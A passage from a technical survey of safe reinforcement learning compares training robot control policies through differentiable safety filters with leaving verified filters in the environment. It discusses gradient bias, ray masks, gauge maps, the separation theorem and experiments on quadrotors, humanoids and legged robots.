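Gros and colleagues derived a corrected gradient in 2020. For a deterministic policy, it is the chain-rule formula from the background, with the filter's Jacobian $M$ between the policy's gradient and the slope of the critic. The formula requires independent active constraints and the second-order condition from the previous section. It ignores states where a constraint is only just active, on the grounds that they have measure zero. A learner that evaluates executed actions but leaves out $M$ generally gets a biased gradient.

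A policy with one parameter shows the bias. It proposes $u_1=\theta$ in two states, and the reward in each is minus half the squared distance from a peak. In one state the peak is at 3 and the filter caps $u_1$ at 1. In the other the peak is at 0 and there is no cap. Above $\theta=1$, raising $\theta$ changes nothing in the capped state and loses reward in the other, so the corrected gradient brings $\theta$ down to 1, for a total reward of $-2.5$. Without $M$, the capped state still contributes an upward slope of 2 to the gradient. Training then settles at $\theta=2$, where the total is $-4$, because the learner gives up reward in the uncapped state for an improvement that the filter blocks in the capped one.

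Q-learning has no separate policy and picks the action with the highest learned value. For this method, Gros and colleagues recommend maximizing the learned value over the safe action set rather than using projection. In the opening example this gives $(1,2)$ directly, but when the value function is a neural network, the maximization can be hard to solve at every time step.

### Why sampled policies need no Jacobian

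A stochastic policy has no usable density for its executed actions. If it draws $u_1$ from a normal distribution with mean 3 and standard deviation 1, the filter executes exactly 1 about 98% of the time. The rule mentioned in the background, which Gros and colleagues prove, avoids the problem by using the raw action's log-probability:

$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(u\,|\,x)\;A(x,\bar u)\big].$$

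The proof replaces the projection with a smooth approximation that keeps actions off the boundary. This approximation is locally invertible, so by the change-of-variables rule, the log-density of the executed action equals that of the raw action plus a term for how the filter stretches or squeezes space. The filter does not depend on the policy's parameters $\theta$, so this term vanishes when we differentiate with respect to $\theta$. The result for the projection follows as the approximation becomes exact.

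Informally, the parameters $\theta$ affect only which raw action the policy draws. Everything after the draw, including the filter, helps determine how well that action turns out. This also explains the result in the third row of the OptLayer table, where the learner used the corrected action's log-probability.

The proof fails if $\theta$ also changes the filter, because the extra term then contributes to the gradient. A system that trains its barrier gain together with its policy would need to account for that term.

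The result is reassuring for sampled methods, but it removes much of the argument for a differentiable filter, because these methods get an unbiased gradient of the right objective without using the filter's derivative. The only experiment by Gros and colleagues uses a sampled method to steer a noisy two-dimensional system inside a circle. Performance improves during training, but the experiment includes no other method for comparison.

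### A loss on the distance

The corrected gradient is correct about the return, but it still lacks any pull across the boundary. The simplest repair adds the squared distance between the raw and executed actions to the loss. Walter and colleagues write it as

$$\ell=\ell_r+c_d\,\|\bar u-u\|^2,$$

where $\ell_r$ is the original loss and $c_d$ is a weight. For a projection onto a fixed convex set, the new term's gradient is $2c_d(u-\bar u)$. It points straight out of the safe action set, so gradient descent moves the raw action straight back towards it. The reward's gradient has no component in this direction, so within a single state the two do not conflict.

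Let $e$ be the distance of the raw action outside a flat boundary. With step size $\eta$, plain gradient descent gives

$$e_{k+1}=(1-2\eta c_d)\,e_k.$$

With $\eta=0.1$, $c_d=1$ and a raw $u_1$ of 3, the excess goes from 2 to 1.6 to 1.28, and after 20 updates it is about 0.023. As long as $2\eta c_d<1$, it never reaches zero, so the raw action stays outside the boundary, the filter stays active, and the reward's gradient in $u_1$ stays at zero. If the reward peaks at $(0,0)$, the robot keeps executing $u_1=1$, just as it did without the distance loss.

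In practice, the policy usually crosses the boundary because training isn't plain gradient descent on one action. With a momentum of 0.9 and the same step size, the raw action crosses on the fourth update. Exploration also helps, because a policy whose mean is 0.023 outside the boundary, with a standard deviation of 0.1, draws about 41% of its actions from inside, where the full reward gradient applies. The distance loss therefore works by bringing the policy close enough for another mechanism, such as momentum or exploration, to move it across.

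If the reward peaks outside the safe action set, the policy should stay at the edge of the set, and the distance loss removes the arbitrary overshoot left by earlier updates. However, the loss adds another weight to tune. When states share network parameters, a large weight can make the policy give up reward in one state to reduce corrections in another, while a small weight may leave some runs stuck.

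### Maps that keep every direction

Another repair changes the filter so that it never sends two raw actions to the same executed action. The ray mask does this by moving every action along a straight line towards the centre of the safe action set. If $c$ is the centre, $d$ the unit vector from $c$ to the raw action, and $\lambda$, $\lambda_s$ and $\lambda_f$ the distances along that line to the raw action, the safe boundary and the limit of feasible actions, then

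$$\bar u=c+\frac{\lambda}{\lambda_f}\,\lambda_s\,d.$$

This shrinks the whole feasible range onto the safe range. Walter and colleagues prove that its Jacobian has full rank wherever the derivative exists, except in a tiny region around the centre. They also propose a hyperbolic ray mask, which replaces $\lambda/\lambda_f$ with $\tanh(\lambda/\lambda_s)/\tanh(\lambda_f/\lambda_s)$ so that safe actions change less.

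For example, suppose the feasible speeds run from $-4$ to 4 and the safe ones from $-1$ to 1. Each entry below gives the executed action, with the filter's slope in brackets.

| Raw action | Projection | Ray mask | Hyperbolic ray mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.4 (1) | 0.1 (0.25) | 0.38 (0.86) |
| 0.8 | 0.8 (1) | 0.2 (0.25) | 0.66 (0.56) |
| 1.5 | 1 (0) | 0.375 (0.25) | 0.91 (0.18) |
| 3 | 1 (0) | 0.75 (0.25) | 0.996 (0.01) |

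The ray mask changes every action except the centre, including actions that were already safe, and it weakens the gradient everywhere. The hyperbolic version barely changes small actions but still changes 0.8 to 0.66. Far outside the safe action set, it passes on only 1% of the gradient, so full rank does not guarantee a strong gradient.

A policy trained with either mask also depends on that mask permanently. To drive at a safe speed of 0.75 through the ray mask, the policy has to output 3, which would be unsafe without the mask.

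The gauge map of Tabas and Zhang builds the same idea into the policy's output. The network's last layer keeps its output $v$ in a box whose coordinates run from $-1$ to 1, and the map stretches or shrinks $v$ onto the safe action set $Q$. If $Q$ consists of all $u$ with $F_i^\top u\le g_i$ for every $i$, the map is

$$G(v)=\frac{\|v\|_\infty}{\gamma(v)}\,v,\qquad \gamma(v)=\max_i\frac{F_i^\top v}{g_i},$$

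where $\|v\|_\infty$ is the largest coordinate of $v$ in absolute value. An output halfway to the edge of the box becomes an action halfway to the edge of $Q$. Each safe action corresponds to exactly one output, and computing it needs no solver.

The formula requires a bounded, flat-sided safe action set with zero in its interior. Tabas and Zhang meet this requirement by shifting the set by the action of a linear controller already known to be safe. They tested the method on a simulated power grid with three generators, training with a deterministic policy gradient. The method kept the generators' angles within their limit throughout training and achieved a lower cost than the linear controller. A network trained with penalties learned to respect the limit during training but broke it again in testing.

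For nonlinear systems a safe controller may be hard to find, so Yang and colleagues use the centre of the largest ball that fits inside the safe action set, which they find by solving a small linear program. On the car-following task, their gauge map trained about a quarter faster than the projection but had a slightly higher cost, 270.9 against 258.3. The gauge map keeps every direction of the gradient, but this brought no visible benefit on that task.

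### Passing the gradient through unchanged

A learner can also apply the filter on the forward pass and ignore it on the backward pass, replacing its Jacobian with the identity. With a projection, this means leaving out $M$, which Gros and colleagues warn against. But the biased gradient can succeed where the correct one gets stuck. For example, if the raw action is $(3,2)$ and the reward peaks at $(0,0)$, the slope in $u_1$ is $-1$ as long as the robot executes $u_1=1$. With a step size of 0.1, the raw action reaches the boundary after 20 updates and then continues to the peak.

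With the peak at $(3,0)$, the same method pushes the raw $u_1$ outwards by 0.2 per update forever. The executed action is still the best safe one, but if the critic later changes, the policy may have to move the raw action a long way back.

With a ray mask, passing the gradient through can lead to the wrong action even in a single state. Walter and colleagues point out that if the best action overall is unsafe, training converges to the point where the line from the centre to that action leaves the safe action set. Suppose the safe action set is the square with both coordinates between $-1$ and 1, and the reward, minus half the squared distance, peaks at $(3,1)$. The best safe action is $(1,1)$, with a reward of $-2$. The line from the centre leaves the square at $(1,\tfrac13)$, with a reward of about $-2.22$. The reward is only about 0.22 lower here, but the gradient would never correct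 the error.

### Three control tasks

Walter and colleagues ran the broadest test of these repairs. They trained policies with short-horizon actor-critic (SHAC), which differentiates the reward through a simulator for a fixed number of steps and uses a critic to estimate the reward after that. They compared it with two sampling-based algorithms, soft actor-critic (SAC) and proximal policy optimization (PPO), for which the filter was part of the environment.

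The three tasks were balancing a pendulum, holding a quadrotor in place, and running a household's battery and heat pump cheaply while keeping the rooms comfortable. Each combination ran with ten random seeds. The table gives the mean return (higher is better) over the runs that converged, with the number that never converged in brackets.

| Task | Learner | No filter | Projection | Ray mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
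| Pendulum | SHAC | −8 (1) | −8 (2) | −8 (0) |
| Pendulum | SAC | −14 (0) | −1,083 (0) | −424 (0) |
| Pendulum | PPO | −596 (0) | −10 (0) | −12 (0) |
| Quadrotor | SHAC | −157 (0) | −333 (0) | −251 (0) |
| Quadrotor | SAC | −1,046 (0) | −338 (0) | −377 (0) |
| Quadrotor | PPO | −1,710 (0) | −402 (0) | −379 (0) |
| Energy | SHAC | −114,164 (1) | −89,167 (0) | −8,793 (0) |
| Energy | SAC | −5,225 (0) | −150,179 (0) | −1,843 (0) |
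| Energy | PPO | −2,739 (2) | −2,293 (3) | −339,006 (0) |

SHAC had the best mean return on the pendulum and the quadrotor with either filter. On the quadrotor with the projection, its lead over SAC was negligible, but it converged in about 46,000 steps, compared with 110,000 for SAC. With the ray mask, its lead was clear. On the energy task, the best sampling-based learner beat SHAC by a wide margin with both filters.

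This does not show that the filter's derivative caused SHAC's lead, because SHAC also had the simulator's derivatives and was already ahead on the two balancing tasks without any filter. The change from the "No filter" column is more informative. On the quadrotor, the projection roughly doubled SHAC's shortfall from zero but greatly improved both sampling-based learners. Walter and colleagues attribute SHAC's loss to the projection removing the gradient that would lead the learner back to the best action, which is usually safe in a balancing task.

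Walter and colleagues suggest that smaller gradients made learning more stable on the noisy energy task. This may explain most of SHAC's large gain there with the ray mask, rather than the fact that the mask keeps every direction. If so, a lower learning rate might have helped as well. They tuned all settings for unfiltered training and kept them unchanged for filtered training.

They then tried the repairs on SHAC:

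| Filter and repair | Stuck runs: pendulum, quadrotor, energy | Effect on learning |
|---|---|---|
| Projection with distance loss | 1, 0, 0 | about equal to no filter |
| Ray mask with distance loss | 0, 0, 0 | faster on the quadrotor, but still slower than no filter |
| Ray mask, gradient passed through | 2, 1, 2 | equal to no filter on the quadrotor |
| Hyperbolic ray mask | 1, 0, 0 | worse than plain projection on the balancing tasks |
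| Hyperbolic ray mask with distance loss | 0, 0, 0 | best on the quadrotor |

The distance loss looks like the most useful repair. Without it, the hyperbolic mask did worse than the projection, even though the mask's Jacobian has full rank and the projection's does not. A gradient that is a hundred times too small seems to be of little use. One pendulum run with the distance loss still got stuck, and Walter and colleagues suspect that they set the loss's weight too low, because the stuck runs needed more corrections than the others.

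Passing the gradient through was the least reliable choice, with five of 30 runs getting stuck, compared with none for the ordinary ray mask. On the energy task, some of the best actions are unsafe, so the wrong optimum described above may be the cause. But with ten seeds per task, a difference of one or two stuck runs is weak evidence.

Changing safe actions did less harm than one might expect. Walter and colleagues also tested a ray mask that left safe actions alone and used an estimate of the centre that takes less computation. It did much worse than the version that moves every action, with a return of $-432$ compared with $-251$ on the quadrotor, and $-79{,}594$ compared with $-8{,}793$ on the energy task. They conclude that a smooth filter helps learning more than one that rarely intervenes, although the two versions also used different centres.

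Training through the filter is slow. On the pendulum, SHAC took about five times as long with the projection as without a filter, and about ten times as long with the ray mask. Much of the ray mask's computing time goes to finding the centre of the safe action set, so it would be faster when an engineer specifies the set directly.

### A learned filter on a simulated quadruped

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* applies the distance loss to a four-legged robot. Its filter has no hand-written barrier. A group of five neural networks estimates whether the robot will stay upright over the next few steps, and the filter moves the raw action just far enough to keep this estimate from falling too fast. For a linear constraint $a^\top u\ge c$, the correction is the earlier closed formula with an extra term in the denominator:

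$$\bar u=u+\frac{\max(c-a^\top u,\,0)}{\|a\|^2+\sigma^2/\lambda}\,a.$$

Here $\sigma$ measures how much the five networks disagree, and $\lambda$ is a fixed penalty on relaxing the constraint. The filter therefore corrects less when the prediction is more uncertain, which is a surprising choice for a safety filter. The paper sets $\lambda$ to 1,000, so the effect is small unless $a$ is also small.

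The policy trains with PPO, which uses the probabilities of raw actions and doesn't need the filter's derivative. The derivative is used only in an "anticipation loss", the squared distance between the policy's mean action and the filtered version of the action it sampled. This loss differs slightly from the distance loss above, and it can pull an already safe mean towards the edge of the safe range. With a fixed cap at 1, a mean of 0.8 and a sample of 1.2, the filtered action is 1, so the loss pulls the mean up towards 1. The paper gives this loss a weight of only 0.01.

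The robot trained in simulation on flat ground and was then tested on flat and uneven ground with random noise in its actions or sudden shoves. The new method generally had the highest success rate, ahead of PPO with a neural barrier function and far ahead of PPO without a filter, which failed quickly under action noise. A horizon of half a second worked best, while one second made the filter too cautious and sometimes lowered the success rate.

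These comparisons are between whole systems, so we can't tell from them how much the anticipation loss contributed, let alone the gradient through the filter. A better predictor of falls could account for the improvement by itself.

Another experiment in the paper compared two versions of the filter and bears more directly on the claim that the filter's derivative is exact knowledge. One version predicted the next state with the simulator's standard model and differentiated through it. The other learned from data how an action affects safety. On uneven ground with strong shoves, the model-based version sometimes predicted a sharp drop in safety when the robot was in little danger, and the filter made unnecessary corrections. The learned version did better under shoves, while the model-based one did better when action noise was frequent. Both versions were differentiated exactly, but if a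 constraint is wrong, its exact derivative still trains the policy to satisfy it.

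## The case for leaving the filter in the environment

A learner that treats the filter as part of the environment never needs the filter's derivative, so the filter can be anything that returns a safe action, such as a projection, a search over future trajectories, or a switch to a backup controller.

The main attraction of leaving the filter in the environment is that engineers can verify it once and retrain the policy as often as they like. If the filter is sound and always on, no policy can cause a violation. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) calls this separation, because the safety argument depends on the filter and not on the learned component behind it. The Simplex architecture, which *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes, uses the same idea. A simple verified controller takes over when the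 advanced one is about to break a safety condition, so nobody has to verify the advanced one. The policy may benefit too. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that a filter computed for the worst case lets the agent concentrate on its task instead of learning by trial and error what to avoid.

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that such a strict filter need not reduce performance.

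### The separation theorem

Some states are failures, and the system must avoid them with probability one, not just on average. Let $\Omega^*$ be the largest set of states from which some policy can stay safe forever, and let $U_{\text{safe}}(x)$ contain the actions that are certain to keep the next state in $\Omega^*$. A perfect filter $\Phi$ satisfies two conditions in every state of $\Omega^*$:

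$$\Phi(x,u)\in U_{\text{safe}}(x)\ \text{ for every } u,\qquad \Phi(x,u)=u\ \text{ for every } u\in U_{\text{safe}}(x).$$

The first condition prevents every violation, and the second makes the filter least restrictive, since it never changes a safe action. Neither requires the filter to choose the closest safe action. The theorem also assumes that every episode starts in $\Omega^*$, that rewards are bounded, and that the dynamics, the reward and the filter don't change over time.

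Under these assumptions, training never leaves $\Omega^*$, whatever the algorithm. An algorithm that converges on ordinary problems of this kind also converges on the filtered one, because the filtered problem is an ordinary problem with different dynamics. If a policy comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best return in the filtered environment, then the policy and filter together come within $\varepsilon$ of the best return that any safe policy can achieve.

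The proof of the last part compares two equations for the optimal value $V$. In the filtered environment,

$$V(x)=\sup_{u}\big\{r(x,\Phi(x,u))+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(x')\,|\,x,\Phi(x,u)]\big\},$$

where $\gamma<1$ is the discount factor and $x'$ the next state. For a learner that may choose only safe actions,

$$V(x)=\sup_{u\in U_{\text{safe}}(x)}\big\{r(x,u)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(x')\,|\,x,u]\big\}.$$

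As $u$ runs over all actions, $\Phi(x,u)$ runs over exactly the safe ones, because the first condition excludes unsafe actions and the second ensures that every safe action is included. The right-hand sides are therefore the same, and since such an equation has only one bounded solution, the optimal values are equal.

For example, suppose a robot can propose speeds of $-1$, 0, 1, 2 or 3 and the filter caps them at 1. The proposals 1, 2 and 3 all execute as 1, so they have the same value. Tabular Q-learning still learns the values of all five proposals if it tries each one often enough. If the best speed is 0, it learns to propose 0, even though three of the five proposals give it the same information. If the best speed is 1, it may settle on 1, 2 or 3, all of which are optimal.

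The theorem is weaker for neural networks trained by gradient ascent, because they usually have no guarantee of reaching the best policy. The earlier run that stuck at $(1,0)$ when $(0,0)$ was better doesn't contradict the theorem, even though a critic that is flat outside the safe action set causes the same problem when the filter is in the environment. The theorem also gives no rate of learning, and it requires $\Omega^*$ to be nonempty. This rules out noise that can push the system anywhere, however rarely, such as Gaussian noise on a robot's position.

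### Zero violations on two driving tasks

Oh and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated two-wheeled car with two tasks: reaching a goal without hitting pillars or walls, and driving fast around a circle inside a square wall. They first trained a backup policy and an estimator of how safe each state is, then built two filters from them. One relies on the estimate. The other simulates the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of the backup policy, and accepts the action only if the car can come to a stop.

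With the simulating filter, the car had no violations in training on either task over five random seeds. The filter that relied on the estimate allowed some, but fewer than the two methods without a filter: soft actor-critic with episodes that end at a violation, and constrained policy optimization (CPO), which limits expected violations. On the goal task, the filtered policies matched the return of soft actor-critic, and CPO caught up only after much longer training. On the circle task, the car learned fastest and earned the highest return with the simulating filter, probably because an unfiltered learner crashes often when it drives fast near a wall.

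These results are stronger evidence for filtered training than for the theorem, because neither filter was perfect and the theorem guarantees only equal performance. The violation count also starts after the filter is built, so it excludes the backup policy's training. That training took 2 million steps, compared with budgets of 100,000 and 150,000 for the two tasks, and presumably involved many simulated crashes.

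### What changes when the filter is on during training

*Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) separates three changes that people often make together. The first is to filter actions during training but record the raw action with the reward that followed. The second is to subtract $\alpha$ times the squared correction from the reward. The third is to start episodes only in states from which the filter can find a safe plan.

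They tested these on a simulated quadrotor that had to fly a figure-eight in five seconds, with position limits slightly tighter than the figure, so perfect tracking was impossible. Their filter planned 20 steps (0.4 seconds) ahead and accepted an action only if a safe trajectory remained. They trained the policies with PPO over five seeds. The table shows results with the filter on at test time, and the highest possible return is 250. The input's rate of change measures chattering, in which the policy repeatedly drives the quadrotor toward a constraint and the filter corrects it each time.

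| Training | Return | Input rate of change | Training steps with a violation | Time per training step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200.2 | 16.4 | 82.8% | 2.3 ms |
| No filter, violation penalty 0.1 | 210.3 | 4.7 | 67.0% | 2.8 ms |
| No filter, violation penalty 1 | 199.1 | 3.2 | 74.5% | 2.8 ms |
| All three changes, $\alpha=0.1$ | 212.6 | 9.4 | 0.23% | 14.6 ms |
| All three changes, $\alpha=1$ | 214.1 | 7.5 | 0.22% | 11.6 ms |
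| All three changes, $\alpha=10$ | 210.7 | 3.8 | 0.22% | 13.5 ms |
| All three changes, $\alpha=100$ | 202.4 | 3.0 | 0.22% | 12.6 ms |

Training violations drop sharply, and the few that remain come from slack that Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues added to the filter's constraints so that it always had a solution. The gain in return over the best unfiltered policy is under 4 points, with standard deviations of about 14, so it could easily be noise.

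Filtering the actions removed most of the violations, and starting from safe states sped up learning the most. Chattering fell steadily as the correction penalty rose. This makes sense, because training in the filtered environment discourages a policy from proposing actions that the filter has to correct only if those actions reduce its reward.

Policies trained with filtered actions and safe starts reached 80% of their final return in about a tenth as many steps as ordinary training, and passed a return of 200 in 40% as many. But with all three changes, each step took five times as long, so reaching 80% of final return would take about half as much time as ordinary training, and passing 200 would take about twice as much. The extra time matters less when the simulator is slow. Policies for the real drone were trained in a more detailed simulator, where unfiltered steps were only 13% faster.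 The real drone's return rose from 263.5 to 316.1 out of 375, although an unfiltered policy trained with a violation penalty reached 311.7.

### A humanoid with no safety reward

In *FAITH*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026) follow the separation more strictly by giving the task policy only the task reward, with no penalty for violations or corrections. They argue that a penalty makes safety and performance compete inside one policy, so the penalty's weight is hard to choose, as Pham and colleagues found with their robot arm.

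Their system learns its filter from data, without a model of the dynamics. A safety critic $Q_h(x,\bar u)$ estimates the worst harm that will follow an action if the system then does its best to stay safe, with positive values for violations. The filter is a second network, which takes the state and the raw action $u$ and returns $\bar u$. It trains to minimize

$$\|\bar u-u\|^2+\lambda\,\max\big(Q_h(x,\bar u)+\delta,\;0\big),$$

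where $\delta$ is a safety margin. The first term keeps the correction small, and the second, with a large weight $\lambda$, pushes the action towards safety. If no safe action exists, a projection is undefined, but this filter still has an answer. An exact minimizer comes within $D^2/\lambda$ of the least predicted harm, where $D$ is the greatest distance between two possible actions. PPO trains the task policy on filtered experience, with the filter fixed during each update.

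The test used a simulated humanoid with 29 joints that had to follow walking commands without any part of its body entering regions reserved for people. With the filter, it stayed out in 99.95% of 4,096 trials (about two failures), compared with 80.37% without one, and kept 97% of the unfiltered return. A simpler barrier filter on the walking commands did almost as well, at 99.71% with practically the same return, even though the walking policy had trained without that filter.

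In a harder test, each trial began with a push to the robot. The learned system was safe in 85.45% of trials, slightly more than the 84.52% for the most cautious barrier filter. Unlike the filter, it fell away from the people when it could not both keep its balance and stay out of the region. Falling lowered its return, which was 80.0 compared with 115.5 for the barrier filter.

Two smaller experiments tested whether the filter and the policy can be developed separately. On the car-and-circle task, Zhang and colleagues froze a finished filter and trained a new policy with it. The new policy was safe in every test and had a return of 18.5, close to the original 19.2, so the filter worked for a policy it had not trained with. But when the filter was added only after the policy had been trained, the return fell to 9.0. Engineers can therefore design the filter separately, but the policy still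 has to train with it on.

### Robots that play to win

Safety is harder to separate from performance when an opponent can exploit a cautious player. In *Turning Safety into Competence*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied a game in which two four-legged robots each try to reach the other's end of a small field. A robot loses immediately if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision.

They first trained a filter for each robot against an opponent that tried only to make it fail. Then they trained the playing policies in the filtered game, against each other and against earlier versions of themselves, with no reward for avoiding corrections. At each step, the filter searches for the closest action that its safety critic accepts, and uses a backup policy if it finds none.

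The separation theorem also extends to games. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing only their own. If both filters are perfect, an equilibrium of the filtered game is also an equilibrium among safe strategies in the original game. If it were not, some player could gain by switching to another safe strategy. Since the filter leaves safe actions alone, that player could gain from the same switch in the filtered game, so the filtered game would not have been in equilibrium.

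In simulated tournaments, the policies trained with the filter beat four kinds of policy trained without it. Wu and colleagues also gave those four the same filter at test time:

| Training | Win rate, symmetric game | With filter added | Win rate, attack and defence | With filter added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the filtered game | 76.5% | – | 77.5% | – |
| Episode ends at a violation | 56.0% | 51.3% | 68.1% | 46.0% |
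| Penalty for violations | 52.8% | 53.5% | 51.4% | 41.6% |
| Violation budget (CPO) | 37.6% | 40.5% | 22.3% | 30.6% |
| Adaptive penalty | 37.2% | 44.6% | 63.0% | 49.5% |

In the symmetric game, adding the filter late made all four policies safer but barely helped them win. In attack and defence, it made three of them win far fewer games, and one of those three became no safer. Wu and colleagues explain that these policies keep proposing unsafe actions and get interrupted, whereas a policy trained in the filtered game learns to "cooperate with the filter". This is plausible, because in a game an untimely correction can lose the match, so the task reward discourages actions that trigger one. On the quadrotor, pushing against the filter hurt performance much less.

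The strongest opponent in the tournament won only 11 percentage points more games than it lost against the filtered policies, compared with 54 to 75 points against the other policies. An opponent trained specifically to beat the filtered policies might do better. Even with the filter, the robots broke a safety rule in 10% of symmetric games. Against a human, a real robot using a filtered policy scored in seven of ten attacks and stayed safe in eight, while the best unfiltered policy scored in five and stayed safe in six.

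### If the filter is too cautious, wrong or slow

A filter that is too cautious blocks some safe actions. This violates the second condition of the theorem, and the policy can then be optimal only among the behaviours that the filter allows. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* proves this for a filter that accepts an action only if a backup policy can still reach a small safe region in time. The paper's system trains through the filter, but the limit also applies when the filter is left in the environment. Replacing a hand-designed backup policy with a learned one made the filter less restrictive and cut the average tracking error from 0.97 to 0.53 metres for a simulated vehicle and from 1.34 to 0.59 metres for a quadrotor, and every test remained safe. Excess caution therefore reduces performance but not safety, and people who favour leaving the filter in the environment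 can accept that and look for a better filter.

A general bound on this cost would be useful, but the available one is loose. *Predictive Safety Filter for Multi-Modal Learned Policies* (2026) shows that filtering a fixed policy lowers its return by at most

$$\frac{\sqrt2\,\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\bar\delta},$$

where $\epsilon$ is the largest advantage of any action and $\bar\delta$ bounds the KL divergence between the filtered and unfiltered action distributions. With $\gamma=0.99$, the factor in front of $\epsilon\sqrt{\bar\delta}$ is about 14,000. For a projection, the divergence is usually infinite, because the filter puts positive probability on a boundary to which a continuous policy assigns none.

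**Wrong.** Errors in the other direction are much more serious. Zhang and colleagues trained policies with several filters on a simple system with a position $p$ between $-1$ and 1, an acceleration of at most 1, and a reward that peaks outside the safe range, at $\pm2$. All results are for starting states from which safety was possible:

| Filter | Return | Safe episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Exact barrier | −219.4 | 100% |
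| Barrier that ignores the acceleration limit, gain 0.5 | −241.4 | 99.95% |
| Barrier that ignores the acceleration limit, gain 3 | −187.5 | 0% |
| Learned filter | −220.6 | 100% |
| Learned filter, safety weight cut to a quarter | −208.2 | 0.01% |

Suppose a barrier with gain $\alpha$ limits the speed to $\alpha(1-p)$. At $p=0.5$ the system can stop in time from a speed of 1. With a gain of 0.5 the barrier allows only 0.25, and with a gain of 3 it allows 1.5, which is too fast. The two unsafe filters also led to the highest returns. A policy trained only on the task reward will use any unsafe actions that the filter lets through and that increase its reward, and its training gives no signal that these actions are unsafe.

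Learned filters are especially likely to have such gaps. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) notes that a safety critic often learns from a policy that only tries to stay safe. A robot that practises safety by never grasping a bag gives the critic little data about dragging the bag along a table, which the filter will later have to judge. *When World Models Lie* (2026) describes similar blind spots in filters trained inside a learned model of the world. Separation can also make the filter itself worse, because the policy influences the filter's training data. When Zhang and colleagues trained their policy without the filter's effects, safety on the simple system fell to 97.5%, and they suspect that the policy's many unsafe proposals made it harder to learn a good filter.

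If a filter is slow, the action it computes may no longer be safe by the time the machine applies it. Ogri, Owolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Compute-Constrained Safety Filters with Neuromorphic Event Triggering*, simulated a spacecraft approaching a target with a delay of 0.05 seconds. An ordinary barrier filter briefly violated its own condition, although the spacecraft stayed in the safe region. Tightening the constraint by a margin prevented the violation. The margin grows with the delay, so a slower filter has to be more cautious. With their numbers, the method has no valid margin, and therefore no guarantee, for delays longer than about 0.057 seconds. *Physical AI* (2026) adds that a filter needs recent estimates of the state and a fallback for when its optimization fails.

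### Do the policy's proposals matter?

The guarantee holds only while the filter is on. People who leave the filter in the environment accept this openly. Oh and colleagues tell engineers to deploy the policy with the same filter it trained with. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues write that dependence on the filter is "not a problem" if it stays on, although two of their four filtered policies lost most of their return without it.

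Leaving the filter in the environment may well be the right choice. Only the executed action affects the world, so if the filter stays on and already turns a proposed 3 into 1, teaching the policy to propose 1 would change neither its safety nor its reward. There is also no proof that a neural network that seems to have learned the constraint will always respect it. On a dangerous machine the engineer would therefore keep the filter anyway, and needing it for safety does not make the policy badly designed.

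This argument depends on how reliable the filter is. Suppose a filter misses one unsafe proposal in 10,000, at random. A policy that makes 50 unsafe proposals per second will get one through every 200 seconds on average. A policy that makes one per hour will take 10,000 hours. With a perfect filter the two policies are equally safe, but with this one the first is useless and the second might be acceptable. Assuming random misses is also optimistic, since a policy trained on the task reward alone will tend to find the misses that increase its reward.

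## The case for teaching the constraint with a separate signal

A policy behind an imperfect filter is safer if it proposes few unsafe actions, and without a filter its safety depends entirely on what it proposes. A team of robots may have to act without one, because a filter for the whole team needs every robot's state and proposed action at each step. If a policy will eventually act alone, it needs to know how to avoid unsafe actions, and filtered training doesn't teach it that. *Learn With Imagination* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2023) points out that a learner that is always shielded from unsafe situations has no obvious way to learn to avoid them.

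*Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin, 2026) describes two gaps in filtered training. An unsafe proposal earns the reward of the safe action that replaced it, so a critic can overvalue the proposal. The filter also keeps the robot out of near-collision states, so the training data contain almost none. Small errors may still lead the robot into these states once the filter is removed.

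The gradient through the filter fills neither gap. But an engineer can train the policy with a penalty on the size of each correction. Another option is to use the filter to compute safe actions in any state, including states no robot has visited, and train the policy on those actions.

### Penalties on corrections

The simplest signal is a penalty in the reward. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues write the general form as

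$$r^\alpha(x,u,\bar u)=r(x,\bar u)-\alpha\,P(u,\bar u),$$

where $\alpha$ is a weight (unrelated to the barrier gain) and $P$ depends on the correction. A constant penalty charges the same amount whenever the filter acts. For the cap $u_1\le1$, with $\alpha=1$, the options compare as follows:

| Raw $u_1$ | Constant | Distance | Squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

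The constant penalty is flat outside the safe action set, so a policy that proposes 3 gets no information about which way to move unless its exploration reaches the edge. The squared distance has a steep slope far from the set, but the slope shrinks to zero at the edge, so it barely penalizes small violations. The plain distance, which Eisele and colleagues use, has the same slope everywhere outside the set. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues got their best results with the squared distance.

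With the filter in the environment, a penalty gives the critic a slope where it would otherwise be flat. Markgraf and colleagues point out that the critic also adds up future penalties, whereas the distance loss on the policy covers only the current correction. An action that is safe now may lead to a state where the policy's next proposal needs a large correction, and the critic can learn to give that action a lower value.

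When the filter is part of the policy, the critic's gradient has to pass through the filter's Jacobian, so adding a penalty to the reward doesn't solve the problem. Markgraf and colleagues therefore train a second critic, which takes the raw action and predicts the discounted sum of future penalties. Its gradient reaches the policy without passing through the filter. In a test on one fixed state of their navigation task, the distance loss moved the action only as far as the boundary of the safe action set, while the second critic moved it inside.

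### Does a penalty change the goal?

In theory, a correction penalty does not lower the highest task reward a policy can earn. If each of a policy's proposals in the filtered environment is replaced with the action the filter would have executed, the robot's path and task reward stay the same and the penalty falls to zero. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues conclude that an optimal policy will never propose an action that needs correcting.

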